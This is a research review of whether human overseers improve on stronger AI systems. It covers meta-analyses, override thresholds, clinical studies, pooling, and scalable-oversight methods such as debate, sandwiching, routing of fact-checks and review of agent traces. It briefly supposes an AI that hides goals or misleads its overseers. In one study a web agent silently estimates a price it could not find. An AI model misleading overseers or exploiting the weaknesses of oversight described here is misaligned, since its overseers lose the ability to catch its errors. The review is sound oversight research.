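In the original study, the AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. They told participants that it was 90% accurate, but of the 30 items each participant saw, it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary ones, 2 of 5 from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another. Some participants also saw a warning on each of the ten difficult items, for example that the model was only 20% accurate on items of that type. On the birds, only the group with warnings achieved complementarity, and the 69% and 90% in the table appear to be the scores of the groups that saw warnings.

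One of the difficult groups of birds was two kinds of woodpecker. People working alone could tell them apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's answer without a warning did significantly worse. Accuracy recovered with the warning, which suggests that people knew enough to correct the AI and only needed to be told when to do so.

The warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so there is only one alternative to the AI's answer. A participant who accepted every verdict without a warning and reversed every verdict with one would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%, without reading any of them (author's own calculation). So being bad at spotting fake reviews can't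 fully explain why participants scored lower than the AI, since they also failed to use the warnings, which required no skill at the task.

In a third task, people labelled satellite images. They were right about 90% of the time on their own, and help from a much less accurate AI made no significant difference. So people who are better than the AI at a task don't necessarily gain from using it.

### Sticking to one's own answer

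Another possible explanation for the pattern in the meta-analysis is that people lean towards their own answers. Suppose a person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 10% of the cases where only she is right. She is fairly good at telling which answer is right, but she is also stubborn.

Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions on which her errors are independent of the AI's. If she is 80% accurate and the AI is 60% accurate, she will finish with 84 right answers, 4 more than she would get alone. If she is 60% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, she will finish with 78, 2 fewer than the AI (author's own calculation). Her discrimination and her stubbornness are the same in both cases, but sticking to her own answer loses her more right answers when the AI is usually the one that is right.

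So people could show gains when they are stronger than the AI and losses when they are weaker, even if they spotted its errors equally well in both cases. Stubbornness is common. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, people who disagreed with the AI kept their first answer about 70% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. I suspect both explanations are partly true, but finding out how much each contributes would take experiments that measure discrimination and stubbornness separately.

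The size of the AI's advantage may matter too. Campagner and colleagues found in clinical case studies that a strong AI advantage can weaken people's efforts to correct the AI.

### Generative AI

For a while, the losses seemed to be disappearing. In the 2024 meta-analysis, average complementarity rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

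The next meta-analysis again found losses. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. Augmentation was 0.53, close to the 2024 figure. Complementarity was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 when experiments with unusually extreme results were left out.

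The figure for complementarity comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because the other experiments didn't measure how well the AI did alone. More than nine in ten of all the effect sizes therefore can't show whether the person improved on the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments that did measure the AI alone may also be unusual in other ways.

The researchers also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. Unsurprisingly, augmentation was greater when the AI was better than the person at the task (p = 0.007). They do not describe a corresponding effect on complementarity, so their account of generative AI has no equivalent of the 2024 split between 0.46 and −0.54. The only moderator of complementarity they single out is division of labour, such as giving the person and the AI different parts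 of a task (p = 0.031).

Augmentation was also greater with division of labour and with explanations from the AI, and smaller for crowdworkers than for other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call all these results exploratory. They tested each moderator separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Testing seven independent moderators that had no effect would give about a 20% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.031 (author's own calculation).

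### A meta-analysis carried out by AI

The new meta-analysis is an example of people relying on AI for work they can't fully check. AI agents searched for papers, screened and read them, and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. In the October 2026 run, they screened 15,495 records by title and abstract and kept 2,403. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the papers it could find and selected the final 420.

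The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. The mismatches on full papers were cases where it couldn't access the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

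That is encouraging, but a sample of 30 is small. Even if Claude missed nothing and those 30 papers had no errors, almost 10% of all the papers could still have them (author's own calculation, at 95% confidence). Vaccaro and colleagues add that models from different companies may make the same mistakes. Fortunately, people can settle any particular doubt in this task by comparing the numbers with the original paper.

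The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English, which also limits the result. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when journals prefer positive results, so the true figure may be lower than 0.53. The pooled average mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a particular AI in a particular job.

### Doctors with and without the AI

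Trained professionals may not use AI any better than the crowdworkers in many of these experiments. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. This difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

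Later trials had more favorable results for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI also improved diagnosis, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But neither trial showed that doctors with the AI did better than the AI alone.

### What the losses mean

A person who scores lower than the AI in a typical advice experiment must have lost more right answers than she gained by overruling it. In the hotel experiment, participants averaged about 21 right answers out of 30, and they would have gotten 22 by accepting all of the AI's advice.

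(She may also have accepted plenty of wrong advice. But the AI makes the same errors when it works alone, so they can't explain why she did worse than it did.)

Researchers could score every one of these tasks, so the losses show that people override the AI badly, not that appropriate reliance has no definition. Both meta-analyses required a quantitative measure of performance, which excludes any task that nobody can evaluate, such as telling whether a highly capable AI has hidden goals.

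I think people who override an AI badly when there is a right answer and some evidence about it will probably do no better when there is less evidence. But the lesson that they should defer more doesn't carry over so easily to tasks nobody can score. Participants in the hotel experiment should have deferred more because the AI was better than they were, which the researchers knew from the scores. Without scores, nobody can establish in the same way that the AI is better.

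Average performance may also be the wrong measure. One reviewer of the 2024 meta-analysis objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions mainly to guard against rare, serious errors, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. Suppose a programmer rejects 40 good changes from an AI, at a cost of £1,000 each, and catches three faulty ones that would each have cost £100,000. She makes 37 more mistakes than the AI would have made alone but saves £260,000.

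The researchers accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. The point is a good reason not to remove the person just because the average is negative. But it applies only if she catches the serious errors, and the pooled averages don't show whether people do.

### Feedback on the right answers

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments made people look worse than they are. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study lasted one session, with about 30 questions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn which cases the AI tended to get wrong. Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that some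 experiments of this kind don't give even an ideally rational person enough information to identify the correct response.

Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers as they went along. Complementarity was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, complementarity was −0.31 without feedback, a clear loss, and 0.30 with it, though the second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48.

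No study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those experiments may account for the difference. Still, the result makes sense, because a person who reads an explanation and then learns whether the answer was right can gradually work out which explanations to believe. Without that feedback, they may believe a persuasive explanation even when the answer is wrong.

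If Berger and colleagues are right, the result is encouraging for radiologists who later see biopsy results and others who eventually learn the answer. It is much less encouraging for an overseer who can't evaluate the task, because she remains in the condition without feedback.

### Dividing the work

The most optimistic reading of the evidence is that advice is a poor way to combine people and AI and that other arrangements would do better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, complementarity was −0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose an option or gave a number, and 0.19 on creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as writing. The difference was statistically significant, but the average for creation tasks came from only 34 effect sizes and was not clearly above zero.

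Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide between a person and an AI than decision tasks are. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each do the whole job, and the person then has to choose between two complete answers.

Only three experiments in the 2024 study assigned separate parts of the work in advance:

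- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone.
- An image classifier estimated how people would label each image. It kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the classifier and 67% for people. (Google DeepMind has tried a similar division in fact-checking.)
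- An AI wrote summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing summaries from scratch.

The average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments alone establish very little. The idea is more credible given the later finding that division of labour is associated with greater complementarity for generative AI.

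The image experiment is especially relevant to overseers who are weaker than the AI, because the people in it did not have to judge the AI's answers. The classifier selected which images to send them, and they labelled those. But the classifier had to predict whether it or a person was likely to do better on each image, and it had learned to do this from images that people had already labelled.

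## What a weaker overseer must do to improve a stronger AI

Most overseers have no classifier to choose their cases, so they see the AI's answer to every question and have to decide when to overrule it. They will overrule some answers that were right, so spotting some of the AI's mistakes isn't enough to improve on it.

### The override threshold

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. The overseer overrides a share s of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. With only two options, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it and overriding a right answer always spoils it, so her final accuracy is

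a + s × (1 − a) − f × a

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

s ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right (author's own derivation). These odds are 4 for an AI that is 80% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. To improve on the AI that is 99% accurate, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

Take an overseer who overrides half of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a ratio of 10. Here is how she would do over 10,000 questions:

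| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1,000 | 400 | 86.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 250 | 475 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |

She is equally good at spotting errors in every row. She helps the weakest AI and harms the other two because a better AI makes fewer errors for her to catch and gives more right answers for her to spoil.

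With more than two options, s includes only the errors she replaces with the right answer. If letting an error through is 20 times as bad as changing a right answer to a wrong one, the ratio she needs at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to about 5.

She can raise her ratio by overriding only when she is very suspicious, but how much this helps depends on her discrimination. Suppose her suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the same width but a higher centre. Participants in the cart experiment had a discrimination score of about 0.6. With that score and an AI that is 80% accurate, she would do best to accept practically everything, overriding about four answers in every 100,000. With a score of 0.9, she could raise an 80% accurate AI to 87%, but a 95% accurate AI only to 95.6% (author's own calculation).

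### Human correction

Campagner and colleagues prove a more general result about the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. It uses three conditions:

- Human correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.
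- Agreement: when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is final.

By their Theorem 1, if agreement holds, complementarity occurs exactly when both kinds of correction hold. Under agreement, the final decision can differ from the AI's answer only by matching the person's. The team therefore beats the AI only if those departures are right more often than wrong, which is human correction. By the same argument with the roles swapped, the team beats the person only if algorithmic correction holds.

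Under Proposition 2, if the AI is more accurate than the person and agreement holds, human correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity, because a team that outperforms the AI also outperforms the person. On yes-or-no questions, this means she must correct more answers than she spoils, which is the same override threshold as before.

These results are mostly arithmetic, so they can't explain why some people override well and others badly, but they do show what to measure. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors improve a stronger AI's results should count how many of their overrides were right. A survey of how much the doctors trust the AI wouldn't measure that.

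Campagner and colleagues also show that appropriate reliance and complementarity are not equivalent. By their definition, a person relies appropriately if, when her first answer was wrong, she accepts right advice more often than she rejects it, and, when her first answer was right, she keeps it more often than she gives it up for wrong advice. Suppose an AI that gets 80 of 100 questions right alone disagrees with her on 44 of them. The AI is right on 32 of the 44, and she is right on the other 12. She switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 32 and keeps her own on 9 of the 12, so she meets both conditions. But she has overruled the AI wrongly 12 times and rightly only 9 times, so she finishes with 77, three fewer than the AI alone.

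### Seven clinical studies

In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Over 1,548 decisions, the radiologists were right 76% of the time on their own, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the final decisions were right 77% of the time. When the radiologists kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so their corrections did not improve on the AI's answers.

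The radiologists were fairly good at spotting errors. They overrode 66% of the AI's wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.3. But overrides improve accuracy only when this ratio exceeds the AI's odds of being right, which are about 4.1 for an AI that is about 80% accurate. With the same two rates, the radiologists would have improved any AI less accurate than about 77%.

The table gives the results for all seven studies, with ratios calculated for this report from the published counts. In every study, clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's answer.

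| Task and type of AI | Person | AI | Final | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (simulated) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (simulated) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding (simulated) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel (simulated) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, colitis (simulated) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
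| Endoscopy, colorectal (real) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays (real) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The last three reached complementarity, with clinicians who performed as well as the AI or better. In the other four, the AI outperformed the clinicians, and the final decisions were worse than the AI's own. So none of the seven shows a clearly weaker overseer improving a stronger AI, although the small-bowel study came close, with 336 good overrides and 350 bad ones.

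The colitis study also shows complementarity without appropriate reliance. In 519 cases, the clinicians' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the clinicians rejected the AI's answer in 345 of them. They made up for this by catching enough of the AI's errors.

Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's efforts to correct it. The counts fit that explanation poorly. In the four studies where the AI was ahead, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 90%, 78% and 64% in the three successful studies. Clinicians facing a stronger AI also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, so they seem to have been more stubborn than submissive. A simpler explanation is that a stronger AI raises the threshold and people don't become more selective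 to match. Seven studies with different tasks and clinicians aren't enough to settle the question.

The simulated AIs are another reason for caution, because errors that researchers choose in advance may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system. Both studies with a real AI reached complementarity, but the X-ray study, which had the largest gain, involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

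### No safe rule for combining two opinions

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for when to follow the person and when to follow the AI is safe in general. For example, a hospital could always follow whichever of the doctor and the AI is more confident. Such a rule might still do better than people who override the AI badly.

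They consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability: for example, 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be "yes". A rule takes these probabilities and returns an answer. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, whatever the questions are. This is a much lower standard than complementarity, but they show that a rule can meet it only by always following the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

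An example built from their proof shows how following the more confident party can fail. A doctor and an AI examine 12 patients, three of whom are ill. The doctor can't tell these three from two of the healthy patients, so she gives all five a 60% chance of being ill, and she is certain that the other seven are healthy. The AI can't tell the three from those seven, so it gives all ten a 30% chance, and it is certain that the other two are healthy. Both are perfectly calibrated. The doctor diagnoses five patients as ill and is right about 10 of the 12, while the AI diagnoses nobody as ill and is right about 9.

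For the three patients who are ill, the AI is 70% confident that they are healthy, while the doctor is only 60% confident that they are ill. The rule follows the AI, so it misses all three and gets 9 of the 12 patients right. If we add 12 more patients with the roles reversed, the doctor and the AI each get 19 of the 24 right, while the rule gets only 18.

The AI's 70% was accurate for its ten doubtful patients as a group but badly wrong for the three on whom the doctor disagreed, and no one could have known this from the two probabilities.

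Because of the exception for certainty, an overseer who is weaker than the AI can always safely let it make the decisions and correct only the errors she is certain of. If she is never wrong when she feels certain, f is zero and every error she catches is a gain, however good the AI is.

Being 99% sure that an AI's answer is wrong is not the same as being certain, and even people who feel certain are sometimes wrong. Suppose the AI is 99% accurate, and the overseer overrides it only when she feels certain it is wrong. If she catches half of its errors this way, she will still do more harm than good if she also overrides more than one in 198 of its right answers.

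The theorem is about the worst case, so a rule could still work well on many real tasks. It also covers only rules that use the probabilities alone. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and a hospital can learn from past cases whether to follow the doctor or the AI when they disagree. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining predictions rely either on a record of how the predictors did on the same cases, which requires known answers, or on some independence between the predictions.

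### Pooling independent answers

In pooling, the person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a formula combines the two. The person only has to do the task herself, without judging the AI's work, well enough to be right on some of the questions that the AI gets wrong.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written medical cases. They used 40,762 diagnoses by physicians and the answers of five language models that are now long out of date. Each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses, and physicians could give one or several. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Those points were multiplied by a weight that depended on how accurate the physician or model that gave it had been on other cases.

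Suppose an AI has a weight of 1 and lists lupus first and sarcoidosis second, while a doctor with a weight of 0.6 lists only sarcoidosis. Lupus gets 1 point. Sarcoidosis gets 0.5 points from the AI and 0.6 from the doctor, for a total of 1.1. The doctor has therefore changed the pooled answer from lupus to sarcoidosis without knowing what the AI said.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding a single physician's answers improved all five. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a physician working alone had included it 30% to 38% of the time. The open-ended questions also helped. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tended to differ from each other, while correct answers matched and added up. A model and a physician were less likely to make the same mistake than two models were.

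This is the best evidence here that a weaker person can improve a stronger AI, but the gain was smallest for the best model. An editorial team had selected the cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics. They also needed cases with known answers to set the weights.

### How large a gap pooling can bridge

If an AI keeps improving and the person overseeing it doesn't, the person's answers will eventually do more harm than good. An experiment on pairs of people suggests when this happens. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked two people which of two brief displays contained a faint target, and had them discuss any disagreement. The pair's sensitivity closely matched the sum of the two people's sensitivities divided by √2.

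By this formula, a pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. If the stronger person has a sensitivity of 1 and the weaker one 0.3, together they have 0.92. The researchers tested this by secretly adding noise to one person's display, and most pairs below 40% did worse than their better member. In another experiment, pairs of similar ability gained from talking without ever being told the right answers. That is encouraging for overseers without an answer key, provided they have another reason to think they are about as good as the AI.

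Doctors show the same pattern. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in an analysis of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses, combining doctors' opinions beat the best doctor in the group only when the doctors were similarly accurate.

When one person and one AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, their answers cancel out unless something else breaks the tie. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) break the tie by having a second person answer independently. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

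The improvement came from correct answers that people would otherwise have rejected. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. The tiebreakers were worse at catching errors, rejecting 47% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who had seen the advice rejected 80%. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the method gained more correct answers than it lost.

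Beating advice is easier than beating the AI. The override threshold overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h and all errors are independent, both will disagree with a wrong answer with probability h² and with a right one with probability (1 − h)². The method therefore improves on the AI only if the AI's odds of being right are less than the square of a person's odds (author's own derivation).

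| Accuracy of each person | The method beats an AI that is less accurate than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

In theory, a larger group of overseers can improve a more accurate AI, even if each member is much less accurate than the AI. People who are each 60% accurate need a lead of 12 votes to justify overruling an AI that is 99% accurate. In a group of 100, that means a vote of at least 56 to 44. If their errors were independent, the group would catch about 82% of the AI's errors while overturning about one in 1,000 of its right answers (author's own calculation).

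Real people's errors are far from independent. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and several image classifiers labeled distorted photographs. The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. A mixed pair therefore had more to gain than two people or two classifiers, but it outperformed both only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the classifier fell within a "relatively narrow band". With no correlation between people and classifiers, the band would have been wider but still limited.

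Groups of people also need to be better than chance. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time. The tiebreaker method did worse there than AI advice accompanied by some kinds of explanation.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's passes a threshold, no rule based on their confidence can outperform the better of the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook how much their information overlaps with the AI's. In this model, complementarity ends once the AI is capable enough, and it ends sooner when the overlap is greater. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models don't naturally make the right kind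 of errors for complementarity on forecasting questions, and that prompting them to err differently from people had little effect.

Independence is also easy to lose. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which a language model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. They want hospitals to check, before adopting a model, how often it and their doctors are wrong about the same patients.

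In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. The hospital finds that they coincide in 1.5%, about twice as many. Before adopting a model, it might require statistical confidence that the overlap is at most 1.2 times the independent rate. But shared errors are so rare that even a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Someone would also have to establish the correct diagnosis in every case audited.

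## Using AI to help people judge AI

An overseer can use AI to become a better judge, instead of pooling her answers with the AI's. If she can't evaluate an answer unaided, an AI could list the answer's flaws, find evidence about it or argue against it. Many proposals for scalable oversight are based on this idea.

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a 200-page lease lets her leave early. One AI quotes a clause that says she can, and the other quotes a later clause that seems to take that right away. She hasn't read the lease, but she can look up both clauses. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than making one convincing, so the AI arguing for the correct answer will usually win.

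### Testing the help on non-experts

Sandwiching tests this kind of help while experts still know the answers. In Ajeya Cotra's example, which Bowman and colleagues retell, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They can question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they can't ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. If doctors then find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, without doctors to correct it.

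Bowman and colleagues' own trial was easier than this because participants saw the right answer after each question. They could see which ways of questioning the AI worked and never had to decide when a method was good enough. They were still overconfident. When their combined answers to the exam questions reached 99% confidence, the highest the experiment allowed, those answers were right 81% of the time.

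A failure in sandwiching is more informative than a success. If a method doesn't help laypeople catch a model's bad medical advice, there is little reason to expect it to help doctors with a model far better than any doctor. A success shows only that the method worked for the people and model tested, on questions that experts could answer. An AI that surpasses every expert may make errors that nobody has learned to recognise, or mislead people more skilfully, and nobody can check whether the method has worked.

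Researchers can at least widen the gap in ability between overseer and AI and measure how quickly an oversight method gets worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Engels and colleagues that did this in four games. Debate did best at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

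In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with a task Google DeepMind needs done, checking facts in its Gemini chatbot's replies. People and an AI rated 1,918 sentences from real replies as accurate or inaccurate. The AI split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, with the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

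The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual participants from an online recruitment site were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

The AI's confidence was 62% or less for 280 of the sentences. It got 60.5% of these right, while the majority vote among people got 71.3% right. So the researchers used people's answers for the 280 and the AI's answers for the rest, which raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct answers than the AI gave alone (author's own calculation).

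This is complementarity with a stronger AI. As in the experiment with the image classifier, people didn't have to judge the AI's answers. The result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they then used to measure accuracy.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could also help people with the hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. They divided about 700 participants into ten groups. One group worked without the AI, and each of the others saw a different selection of its output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

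| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is the author's own calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Only the search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement overall. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they did enough harm when it was wrong to cancel most of the benefit. When the AI gives a verdict with reasons, people can adopt it without weighing the evidence, and the AI gives reasons for its wrong verdicts too. With quotations, readers have to draw their own conclusions, and the quotations may be useful even when the AI has misread them.

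People also over-relied when they saw a verdict with a confidence score, even though the score was never above 62%. A verdict alone also lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. Offering people double pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

Routing makes the AI's verdicts riskier to follow. About seven in eight verdicts were right over the whole set, so following them would usually have helped. But routing removes the cases on which the AI is reliable, and in those left for people, two in five verdicts are wrong.

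In a further round, people saw the search results and quotations, and enough people rated each sentence to take a majority vote. The vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. This was significantly better than routing sentences to unaided people, but people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain.

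A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Participants from the same pool scored 82.7% individually on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the AI's verdicts and confidence along with the quotations were less accurate than people working alone. Presumably participants had learned to find the kind of evidence the AI quoted, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

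### What routing takes for granted

Three human raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence in this study, and the majority label counted as correct. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate. But the case for routing depends on the 280 sentences that were difficult for the AI, which may also be the hardest to label. If the trained raters made the same mistakes as the online participants on these sentences, the study would have scored the participants' wrong answers as correct and the AI's correct answers as wrong.

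Routing also works only if low confidence is a sign of error. Jain and colleagues confirmed this by comparing confidence with labels, and they warn that other AI raters may be poorly calibrated. An overseer with a new kind of task and no labels would have to assume that 62% confidence still meant the same chance of error.

Even when an AI's confidence is well calibrated, many of its errors never reach a person. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences it rated with more than 62% confidence (author's own calculation). Routing did not send those sentences to a person, so their errors remained.

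### Researching an answer you have already seen

People who do well by questioning an AI may just be combining their knowledge with the AI's. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' trial. Participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The paper suggests that they often gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy stops working once the AI knows everything they know. But it can't explain their gains on the long stories, which they had no time to read. Harder questions also probably led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the wrong answers.

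The same researchers ran two experiments on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the AI's original answers. The half who read the AI's arguments for both options before the conversation scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the first group did clearly better on the questions the AI got wrong.

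The other experiment gave people much more time. *Confirmation bias* reports that 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested finding the exact meaning of the verb.

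People with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%. The top two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants, though a group of ten is too small to support strong conclusions.

Looking things up made participants more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that participants who found support for any of the AI's claims took it as support for its conclusion. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong answer about contract law can still describe most of the law correctly.

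The lists may have been poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so these results don't rule out that better suggestions would help.

### Reviewing what an agent did

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, give their overseers far more to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six people noticed.

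The agent had kept a full record of its actions, but participants found it long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. People rejected 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures are only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

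The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged eight results, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary record. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it.

That difference is two judgements out of 48, and both came from people accepting correct results. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with the new interface and 11 of 24 without it (author's own calculation). But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

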